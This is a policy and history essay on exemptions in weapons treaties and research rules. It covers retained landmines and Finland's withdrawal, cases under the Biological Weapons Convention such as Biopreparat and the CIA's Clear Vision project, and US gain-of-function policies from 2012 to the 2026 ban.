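Where reports do exist, outsiders have been able to use them. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2021) listed seven states that had never reported using any retained mines. One was Sri Lanka, which three years later used more than any other member. By 2025, only Burundi, Cabo Verde, Togo and Oman remained on the list. Oman may not belong there, since ICBL-CMC's own table shows that it used 30 mines in 2024.

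Readers can also compare reports from different years to catch figures that don't add up. Sri Lanka declared 7,339 mines for 2023 and used 2,304 the following year, which should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121, or 1,086 more. ICBL-CMC suggests that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting them, though a clerical error is also possible.

Several governments have cut their stocks on purpose. Six of the current large holders have given up a total of 19,083 mines as surplus. Bulgaria gave up 6,446 and Türkiye 5,159. Landmine Monitor listed Nicaragua, Portugal and Benin as holders in 2020 but no longer did by 2025.

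It is hard to say how much of this the reporting duty caused. A government that must report the same number every April, and then hear campaigners read it out at a meeting, has some reason to reduce it. But old explosives are also expensive to guard and dangerous to store. Angola blamed the weather and the mines' condition, and did not mention pressure from other members. Bangladesh has reported its unused mines and heard the same criticism without changing course. Reporting most likely helps officials who already want to get rid of the mines, but has little effect on others.

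### Did Finland's training mines help it leave?

Finland's record looks most like a disguised reserve. It declared 16,500 mines when it joined the treaty and had used fewer than 1,000 by the end of 2024. At that year's rate of 82, the remaining 15,509 would have lasted 189 years. Finland's president made a statement on withdrawing from the treaty in July 2025, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. ICBL-CMC had already pointed to the combination of a large retained stock, an imminent exit and a stated intention to lay mines along the Russian border. Overton (2026) criticised the Finnish plan in October 2026 for the danger it posed to civilians, in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*.

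The training mines amount to about 1.6% of the million in that plan. Spread along Finland's roughly 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, there would be one every 86 metres, too few to stop an army. A government that meant to use Article 3 to stay armed would have needed to keep far more.

Possession of training mines did not drive the withdrawals from the treaty. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group, reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had left by the time the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor appeared in November. Of the five, only Finland was on either list of states with retained mines. The other four left without such a stock, while Bangladesh, which has the second-largest, has stayed.

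Russia is the obvious explanation for the five withdrawals from the treaty. All five states border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they left within a few months of each other. Russia never joined the treaty and has an estimated 26.5 million anti-personnel mines.

The treaty's history also explains why Finland had to leave to rearm. At the Oslo conference in 1997, one state proposed letting members use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security. Maslen and Herby report that the others rejected this because they felt such an exception would undermine the entire treaty. A member that wants mines for its defence therefore has no exception to invoke. It can withdraw, as Finland did, or openly break the rules. Ukraine, still a member, received American mines in late 2024, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy publicly welcomed them as essential to stopping Russian assaults,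 without claiming that they were for training.

The retained mines may still have helped Finland. Its engineers had access to working examples and to specialists who knew how to store and handle them. A manufacturer could measure a mine or copy its fuze without using it up, so the yearly count would not have changed. There is no evidence that this happened while Finland was a member of the treaty, which would have forbidden it, but the declarations could not have revealed it.

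Once the withdrawal took effect, Finland's 15,509 mines legally stopped being training mines, so the purpose test, the cap and the duty to report no longer applied to them. If nothing else has changed since the 2025 count, 61 holders now have about 94,700 mines, 14% fewer than in that count, although no mines were destroyed.

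## How did biological defence programmes come close to weapons work?

Campaigners can criticise the size of Bangladesh's landmine stock, but quantity is a less useful measure for germs because they multiply. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore relies mainly on what the germs are for. This test did not stop the Soviet Union from running an enormous weapons programme, and it left lawyers arguing over whether several smaller American projects were legal.

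### What Article I bans

In Article I of the convention, members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of things. The first is microbes and toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities" that have no protective, preventive or other peaceful justification. The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed" to spread such microbes or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax if it can justify the strain and the amount. The ban on weapons has no such exception, so a government can't justify a germ bomb by calling it protective.

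Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a United Nations introductory note on the Biological Weapons Convention, calls its rule on microbes and toxins a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. He reads the permitted purposes as including vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and air filters. But the treaty does not list forbidden germs, set amounts or define "peaceful purposes". It also does not include research among the forbidden activities, so whether work is allowed can depend on when research becomes development. The same problem arises with civilian experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

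An outsider applying Article I has to work out what the holder intends. Scientists testing an anthrax vaccine on monkeys need inhalable spores, and so does an attacker. Quantity settles the extreme cases, since no vaccine trial needs tonnes of spores, but for a few grams the outsider needs to know why somebody made them. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework* (2025), regard the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness.

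This weakness also leaves innocent states without a good way to clear themselves. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and in 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that Washington was backing biological weapons work in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the Russian claim, but the treaty has no inspectors to investigate it. Bijl and colleagues propose grading laboratories on things an auditor can observe, such as unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, poor safety planning and refusal of outside review. The idea is sensible, but they would allow the grades to be averaged, so a laboratory could offset a bad grade for secrecy with a good one for safety planning.

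### The CIA's shellfish toxin

The first well-documented case predates the treaty. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins in February 1970, and the Defense Department drew up plans to destroy all stocks, according to the National Security Archive. The Army also held toxins for the CIA at Fort Detrick, its biological laboratory in Maryland. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, moved them to an agency storeroom in Washington.

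They stayed there for five years. When CIA staff began looking into old projects, colleagues who knew about this one had the impression that the material had been destroyed, but nobody could find a record of its destruction. According to the CIA, a search then turned up about 11 grams of shellfish toxin (a nerve poison) and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Edward Schantz, a scientist who had worked on the toxin for the Army, estimated that 11 grams was about a third of all the shellfish toxin anyone had ever produced.

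The Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies under Frank Church held hearings on the matter in September 1975, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1975). Schantz testified that Nixon's order covered shellfish toxin without question, and that the Defense Department had explained to him in detail what the order said. Gordon testified that nobody had told him the CIA's leaders wanted the agency's stock destroyed. Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time of the order, had testified that the presidential document was too secret to show to lower-level employees, including those who worked on biological warfare.

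The CIA secretly kept its shellfish toxin in breach of President Nixon's order. For most of the five years this broke no treaty, because the convention took effect only in March 1975. The toxin looked like idle stock, and physiologists, who use shellfish toxin to study nerves, had no access to it. Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Time also reports that the storeroom already held other poisons that the agency considered exempt from Nixon's order, because it did not intend them as general weapons of war. Someone who accepted that reasoning could easily have applied it to the toxin too.

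### A weapons programme inside civilian institutes

The Soviet Union helped to write Article I. In August 1971 it and six allied states submitted a draft of the convention, and the United States submitted an identical one. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government was expanding its weapons programme through a new organisation called Biopreparat, which ran nominally civilian institutes and factories. Some of them did make vaccines and medicines, but others worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons.

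Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet biological weapons programme describes layers of cover stories. Outsiders were told that the institutes did civilian biotechnology. Some people with partial clearance were told that the secret part was defence against foreign germ weapons. The research exemption thus served as a cover story, and it was convincing because a scientist who makes plague resistant to antibiotics needs much the same laboratory whether the purpose is defence or attack.

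The programme's scale would have exposed it to anyone able to inspect it. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he left for the United States in 1992, said that its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation. That would breach Article I's restriction on quantities on any reading, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect Stepnogorsk.

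Even a fatal accident did not settle the matter. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) puts the toll at roughly a hundred. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The treaty let other members complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Fifteen years later, in 1994, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published evidence that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

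People who had worked in the programme did more to expose it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what his colleagues were doing. British and American officials toured four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still maintained that the work was defensive. Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence the next year. This is the one proven case of a state using the convention's protective purposes to hide a large weapons programme. The Soviet leadership decided on the programme from the start, so it was a breach under cover of defence rather than a gradual drift into weapons work.

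### Three secret American projects

In 1989 the US Defense Department set out limits on its biological defence programme in an environmental impact statement. It said the programme "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones", and ruled out attempts to create new disease-causing organisms. The work was unclassified, though results could be secret, and the department listed the laboratories and contractors involved. The same year Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick, told a Senate committee that making a weapon would involve solving the problems of stability, dissemination and delivery, and that these activities were "clearly prohibited by the Biological Weapons Convention".

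During the 1990s this openness gave way to secrecy. Rosenberg, a biologist who campaigned for stronger verification, suggests that this was a response to UN inspectors' findings in Iraq, disclosures by Soviet defectors, and the attempted germ attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* described three secret projects, and the legal case for them varies considerably.

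Project Bacchus is the easiest to defend. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, built a small plant from commercially available equipment to see whether an attacker could do the same unnoticed. The plant produced simulants, harmless microbes that behave like anthrax. Article I does not forbid harmless microbes, and fermenters are not weapons. The objection is that the same plant could have made anthrax with different ingredients, and other countries would have had to trust the US government about what was in it.

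The Defense Intelligence Agency's plan, usually known as Project Jefferson, was to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. Rosenberg describes Jefferson as a larger project with many parts, spread across several agencies and contractors. The argument for making the strain was that the US had been vaccinating its troops against anthrax since 1998 and needed to know whether the vaccine would work against this strain. Making a small amount for that test fits the words "protective purposes" well.

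Critics answer that a state should not engineer more dangerous germs at all, even to study them. In November 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations, including Rosenberg's working group at the Federation of American Scientists, drafted a code of conduct that would rule out creating novel agents for threat assessment. But this clause would not have stopped the project, because the code defines "novel" as not previously existing and the Russian strain already existed. The code also refers to the convention's "spirit and intent", which suggests that its drafters did not think the letter of Article I was enough.

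Clear Vision is the hardest to defend. The CIA built copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that a warhead would scatter over a target to spread germs. Staff filled the copies with simulant instead of germs and tested how they fell and dispersed their contents. Officials questioned the project's legality three times between mid-1999 and early 2001. The CIA's lawyers held that it was legal, and the work went ahead.

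The CIA's copies of a Soviet bomblet arguably fell under the treaty's ban on means of delivery, which has no exception for protective purposes. The CIA's defenders could say that the copies had no explosive fuses and were not functional arms, but the ban covers "equipment" as well as weapons, so the missing fuses may not matter. They could also say that the copies were not designed for hostile use, since the aim was to learn how to protect people from the original. Under the draft code, however, "designed" refers to what a device is suited to do, and a faithful copy has the same design as the original. This reading is more persuasive, because if the word referred to the builder's intentions, a government could stockpile germ bombs without breaching the treaty as long as it meant well.

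No court or treaty body has ruled on the question, so Clear Vision remains only a probable breach. There is stronger evidence that American work drifted beyond its original limits. The 1989 statement and Huxsoll's testimony set out those limits, but by 2001 American agencies had studied delivery and planned to engineer a pathogen, although the government had not openly revised the limits. The work had moved to agencies that the 1989 statement did not cover, and Rosenberg writes that the most senior officials did not know about most of the secret projects.

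At least some people in government saw that such gaps could be useful. A report on a November 2000 meeting in London, where American and British defence officials discussed non-lethal weapons, includes the remark that treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention "do not apply" to the US Departments of Justice and Energy. It recommends agreements with those departments where the Defense Department is "prohibited from pursuing" a promising technology. The remark is legally wrong, because Article IV of the convention requires each member to prevent forbidden activities anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and Tuzmukhamedov mentions no exception for particular ministries.

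Other accusations from the period rest on much weaker evidence. Rosenberg reports that the Army made hundreds of bomblets at its Edgewood Arsenal in the late 1990s, but she relies on one unnamed source. She also found a public description of aerosol experiments at Edgewood and Sandia National Laboratory, which were to use infectious agents as well as simulants in chambers of up to 155 cubic metres. She thinks the data would be more useful for attack than defence. She may be right, but models of how germs spread through the air also help to place detectors, and a government hiding a weapons project would be unlikely to describe it in a public report.

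### Measuring a threat by making it

All three projects were threat assessment, the practice of making a threat in order to measure it. In this work, each answer leads to a question that scientists can settle only with another dangerous sample. Suppose analysts hear that a rival has a strain that defeats a vaccine, so army scientists make the strain and test it. If the vaccine fails, they need a better one, and then they need to know how the rival could defeat that one. If the vaccine works, somebody will ask whether a different alteration would get past it. Then they have questions about drying the spores, particle size, and the bomb.

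The purpose test doesn't limit how far the work can go, because the purpose is equally protective at every step. The programme's own inventions become new threats to defend against, since they might leak or a rival might think of them too. Rivals who know about the work but can't see it have reason to start their own. AI developers face a similar cycle when they train a model to attack to find out how well models can attack.

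Rosenberg argues mainly that the practice doesn't help. She writes that nobody can protect a whole civilian population from a germ attack in advance, and that there are too many possible new pathogens to prepare for each one by guesswork. General measures such as detection, diagnosis and public health would do as much good. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see what Clear Vision could have changed, because anyone planning a response to a bomblet should assume the worst anyway.

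Defenders of threat assessment can reply that it helps planners decide which vaccines to buy and where to put detectors. A detector that recognises a wet spray of a harmless simulant may miss finely milled spores of the real agent. Armies, unlike cities, can vaccinate everyone beforehand, so testing a vaccine against a known enemy strain can lead directly to a better one. A planner who always assumes that a bomblet works perfectly may also waste money on protective equipment for an area many times larger than the one at risk, and neglect a more likely threat.

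These replies are strong for the Jefferson strain, which existed and threatened the effectiveness of a vaccine in use, but weaker for strains that nobody is known to have made. Even the critics would allow some realistic samples. The draft code permits spraying live agents at laboratory-bench scale for detection, prevention and treatment, and in exceptional cases it would allow a small amount of agent in weapon-ready form if the state declares it. The remaining disagreement is largely about scale and secrecy. The critics have the stronger case on secrecy, since the Pentagon itself said after the *New York Times* article that no critical information had been lost.

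### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick, where scientists used them to test vaccines on animals. In 2010 the FBI closed the case and named Bruce Ivins, the vaccine researcher in charge of the flask, as the only culprit. He had killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

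The FBI's scientific case rested on four genetic mutations in the letter spores. Investigators looked for them in about a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each to the flask. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences agreed that these results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but found that the science alone could not prove it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the statistical work in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so many spores without anyone noticing. The FBI had previously pursued another scientist, formerly at Fort Detrick, whom the government later cleared and compensated.

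The spores therefore probably came from a defence laboratory, but it is less certain who sent them. If the FBI is right, one employee with access was enough for a lawful stock to be used for murder, and the case does not fit any of the usual complaints about exemptions. The Army was entitled to keep the flask, and the laboratory used it for real work.

Rosenberg wrote in January 2003, years before the genetic work was finished, that the anthrax attacker was almost certainly someone inside the biodefence establishment, and this has held up fairly well. She also called the attacks the "first fruits" of the American fixation on threat assessment. That claim has not held up, because the flask held spores for testing vaccines, a kind of work that her own side's code of conduct allows. A ban on threat assessment would not have removed the flask. The investigation did, however, reveal that the Army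 had for years been secretly preparing anthrax in a form that spreads easily through the air, a practice that outsiders thought had ended with Nixon's order.

### What states declare

The United States did not list any of its disputed projects in its confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Members added a form on defence programmes in 1991. Each government uses it to state whether it has such a programme and to describe the aims, funding and share of work done by contractors. The government also gives each main facility's location, laboratory floor space and staff numbers, the types of microbes and toxins studied there, and any outdoor aerosol tests. It doesn't have to declare the amounts it holds, although whether Article I permits a holding depends partly on quantity.

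Each government also decides what belongs to its defence programme. The United States appears to have declared only the Defense Department's official programme, leaving out the CIA and other agencies. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the late 1980s, while Biopreparat was still making weapons. Even an honest official can have trouble, because in many countries the person who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from other ministries, as Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, explained in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

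More governments file declarations than used to. Fewer than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. Guthrie (2025), in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, counts 113 declarations in 2024, about 60% of the current 189 members. Another 102 had arrived by mid-August 2025, and the number of states that had never filed had fallen from 62 to 35 in five years. The support unit has run 55 training sessions since 2022, which has probably helped.

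Most declarations, however, are closed to the public. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that only 31 of the 104 declarations they counted for 2023 were public. In 2025 the share was 35%, so fewer than one member in five had published anything for that year. Campaigners on landmines could compare a country's figures from one year to the next and ask about any gap, but nobody outside government can do this for most countries' biological programmes.

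Governments can read all the declarations but mostly don't. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 national officials who handle the declarations. Only 7% regularly read those of other countries, while 30% hardly did and 29% never did. The sample was small and made up of people who had chosen to attend, so the true share of regular readers may well be lower. Still, 77% saw value in discussing the declarations together.

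Nobody verifies the declarations because members never gave anyone the job. The support unit collects and circulates them but has no mandate to check or even summarise their contents. Members still disagree about whether they are obliged to file. The declarations were not designed to assess compliance and, according to the United Nations briefing, can't substitute for verification. Chemical defence laboratories, by contrast, have to admit inspectors.

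### The protocol that failed, and the talks in 2026

Members tried to fix this in the 1990s by negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have required states to declare their defence facilities and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further negotiation on it. It said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

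Rosenberg thinks the secret projects were the real reason for the rejection. Two weeks before it, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, conceded to a House subcommittee that several agencies did biological work that raised "ambiguities" about its purpose, and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures to protect that work. This is good evidence that the projects contributed to the rejection, but it does not show that they were decisive, because concerns about commercial secrets and weak verification were also real, and Rosenberg herself calls the final draft minimal. The *New York Times* article appeared six weeks after the rejection. Allied officials told her privately that they would have protested openly if the attacks of 11 September had not followed a week later.

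Members then did little on the subject for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda again. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. The agreed parts include the passage on confidence-building measures. But members can still go back on any of it until they adopt the whole report, which requires consensus. Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements.

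The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. An agreement would create two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help members cooperate. The draft leaves verification to another working group, which would discuss what to verify and whether the arrangements could be binding. In the meantime, a government could repeat Clear Vision without expecting an inspection.

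## How did the rules on gain-of-function research handle exceptions?

Civilian scientists who make pathogens more dangerous mostly work in the open, unlike the staff of secret defence projects. They apply for public grants and publish their results, so a government that funds the work can read about an experiment before it starts. Since 2012, American officials have used this advance notice to try to identify which experiments are worth the risk. They have changed the criteria several times, but they have usually let the people who want to do or fund a project make the first decision about how to classify it.

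### The bird-flu experiments

In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated surface protein from H5N1 onto the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic. Both teams chose ferrets because ferret airways resemble human ones.

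Supporters argued that the experiments showed health officials which mutations to look for in birds, since H5N1 might acquire the same ones naturally. Critics replied that nobody knows whether the laboratory strain will ever arise in nature, and that vaccine makers respond to threats that do arise there. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that such work has taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect and spread, but that there is still no broad agreement on whether it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four thought it had helped and four did not.

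Estimates of the danger differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated that each year of laboratory work on such a virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that in his laboratory this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on records of infections across many laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions greatly reduced the risk. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from this kind of research, though some raised the possibility that COVID-19 did.

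Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that the flu researchers voluntarily stopped work until January 2013. During the pause, in March 2012, the government issued its first general policy. It listed 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making an agent spread more easily. A project needed extra scrutiny only if it involved something from both lists. The second list included weakening the effect of a vaccine, but made an exception for research with a clinical or agricultural justification.

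### A pause with a way through

Laboratory accidents helped bring about the next change. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. The White House ordered reviews of the safety rules after that year's incidents, according to Wolinetz's (2024) Senate testimony. In October it also stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air.

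The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since let ten of them go ahead, five on flu and five on MERS.

Nearly half of the projects received exceptions, and at least some of them had a strong case. MERS was killing people in the Middle East at the time. Ordinary mice can't catch it, so researchers had to adapt the virus to mice before they could test drugs and vaccines on them. Adapting the virus makes it more harmful to a mammal, which brought the work under the pause, but not necessarily more dangerous to people. The procedure for granting exceptions is harder to defend than the result, because the agency that had chosen to fund the work also decided whether it was urgent.

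### Four projects in seven years

The government meant the pause to last only until it had a permanent policy. Its biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2016), considered an analysis of risks and benefits by the contractor Gryphon Scientific and proposed focusing on the small class of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework along these lines and ended the pause.

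Under the framework, a department-level group reviewed proposals that were likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This was a germ that could already spread widely and kill many people, and that somebody had made more transmissible or more virulent. The definition excluded strains that came from disease surveillance and strains that scientists altered to develop or produce vaccines, so a vaccine maker did not need to ask for an exemption. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process was too weak.

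NIH had referred only four projects to the group by July 2025. Three went ahead after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Early approvals included new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, which the public learned about in 2019 from a report in *Science*, not from the government.

For comparison, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the 2012 list. That list includes anthrax, which does not normally spread between people, so these figures do not show that hundreds of dangerous projects escaped review. But researchers described their own experiments, and the department's reviewers saw only the proposals referred by a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute, which was considering whether to fund them. If the committee thought a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could accept the review,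 drop or change the sensitive part, or submit a new proposal.

The small number of referrals may therefore mean that the framework worked, because researchers gave up risky experiments to avoid a slow review. It could equally mean that the committee read the definition narrowly. It would help to know, for example, how many proposals the agencies reviewed and how many they turned down over risk, but those figures are not public. HHS reports some of this information to other federal bodies. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS standardise the terms it uses to identify such research, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

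### How a definition decided the Wuhan case

The dispute over an NIH grant for bat coronavirus research shows how much can depend on the definition. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, held the grant and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, during the funding pause, the researchers proposed building hybrid viruses by putting surface proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a related bat virus. An ad hoc committee of NIH scientists had to decide whether the pause applied. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, describes the members as worried but willing to rely on assumptions. The group campaigns against this kind of research, so its description of the emails is not neutral.

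NIH decided that the pause did not apply, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to mammals. It told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Some hybrids later grew much better than the original in mice that carried a human receptor. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also did not send the grant to the department's reviewers under the 2017 framework. It reasoned that these bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they could infect people.

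Officials later gave Congress answers that sound contradictory because they defined gain-of-function research differently. Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute, said in 2021 that NIH had not funded such research in Wuhan. In 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, said it had, in the generic sense of the term. Fauci was using the definition in the rules, and Tabak was using the ordinary scientific meaning. GAO's definition covers any change to a microbe's traits that could increase the risk of human illness or death. That includes a 2015 experiment with a hybrid of SARS and a bat coronavirus, and even self-spreading vaccines for wild animals.

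A reviewer can thus apply the rules correctly and never examine an experiment that most virologists would call gain-of-function. The 2017 definition also worked badly for unfamiliar viruses, because researchers needed some idea of whether a virus could infect people before anyone would review the work, and that was often what the experiment was meant to find out. The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question that can't be settled from the paperwork on this grant.

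### Two rewrites and a second pause

Lipsitch and others had wanted wider rules since the bird-flu experiments, and the pandemic strengthened their case. COVID-19 kills a small fraction of those it infects, so a review limited to highly lethal germs might have missed a virus like it. The advisory board's 2022 draft would have extended review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2022). A new White House policy, issued in May 2024, brought more experiments under review but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (*Science*, 2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not tell the public more about the risky work.

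The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted two months later that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September, and the replacement came more than ten months after that. During the delay, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complained that no new policy had appeared and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

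The order also started a second pause. Agencies could make exceptions but were told to report each one to the White House for review, which was stricter than in 2014. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, but the definition in the June 2025 NIH notice, as quoted by the University of Maine, covers any infectious agent or toxin that an experiment makes more harmful or more transmissible. NIH told everyone it funded to check their own projects against that definition.

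The pause applied to 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden epidemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. These cases suggest that the pause affected work well outside the original dispute.

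### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House science office approved it on 20 July and published it eight days later. The ban applies if an experiment seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The examples below illustrate what the wording could describe, and some of them might pass the second test.

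| Outcome | Work that the wording could describe |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful | Creating "mirror" microbes out of mirror-image molecules, which a footnote mentions |
| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect | A 2001 experiment that produced mousepox able to defeat vaccines |
| Resistance to treatment, or escape from detection | Growing a virus alongside a new drug to see how it becomes resistant |
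| Greater stability, transmissibility or spread | The bird-flu experiments of 2011 |
| A change in the hosts or tissues it infects | Adapting MERS to mice in order to test drugs |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | Weakening a crop's defences to study a fungus |
| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | Rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus |

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which led to closer review and applied to only 15 agents. The outcomes can now lead to a ban, and they apply to any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. The new rules also omit the old exception for vaccine-related work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

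Whether ordinary microbiology stays legal therefore depends mostly on the test of societal consequences. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. The researcher has to forecast these consequences, often for an experiment whose result is unknown. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists run experiments because they can't always predict what will happen, according to Huxiu.

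### The ways through

A project that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes counts only as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after an independent review body has checked that the ban does not cover it. A project belongs in this category if experts think the outcome is reasonably likely, not just technically possible. A project with a "substantial risk" of the same outcome is banned, but the policy does not define "substantial". A researcher who expects a one-in-ten chance of making a virus more transmissible can't tell from the text whether to seek review or abandon the project.

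The definition of the plan that researchers must submit to the review body adds to the confusion. The plan must describe changes that keep the work outside the ban, and it is "not a plan on how to allow" either dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Yet elsewhere the policy permits potentially dangerous research after review. The drafters probably meant that researchers should redesign an experiment until it is no longer dangerous, but then it is unclear what the review body would be approving.

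The 2026 policy is less generous to countermeasures than the 2017 framework was. It does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products", or of countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. But a footnote to the ban says only that the benefit of work towards countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm to society. It doesn't state who does the weighing, or whether a large benefit can exempt an experiment from the ban. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks makers of antiviral drugs to find out how a virus becomes resistant, and the usual method is to grow resistant virus on purpose. Under the policy, a scientist with a federal grant for that work would have to judge whether it could seriously harm society, and whether the drug's benefit would justify the risk.

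In an emergency, agencies can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days instead of the usual 90. The benefits must exceed the risks, and the work must be either necessary for the response to a declared health or farming emergency, or "critical to national security". An agency head must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser. The faster review does not lift the ban, so it is narrower than the 2014 exception. But the policy does not define "critical to national security", and the review body will leave anything that could compromise national security out of its annual public report, so outsiders may never learn how often defence agencies use this route.

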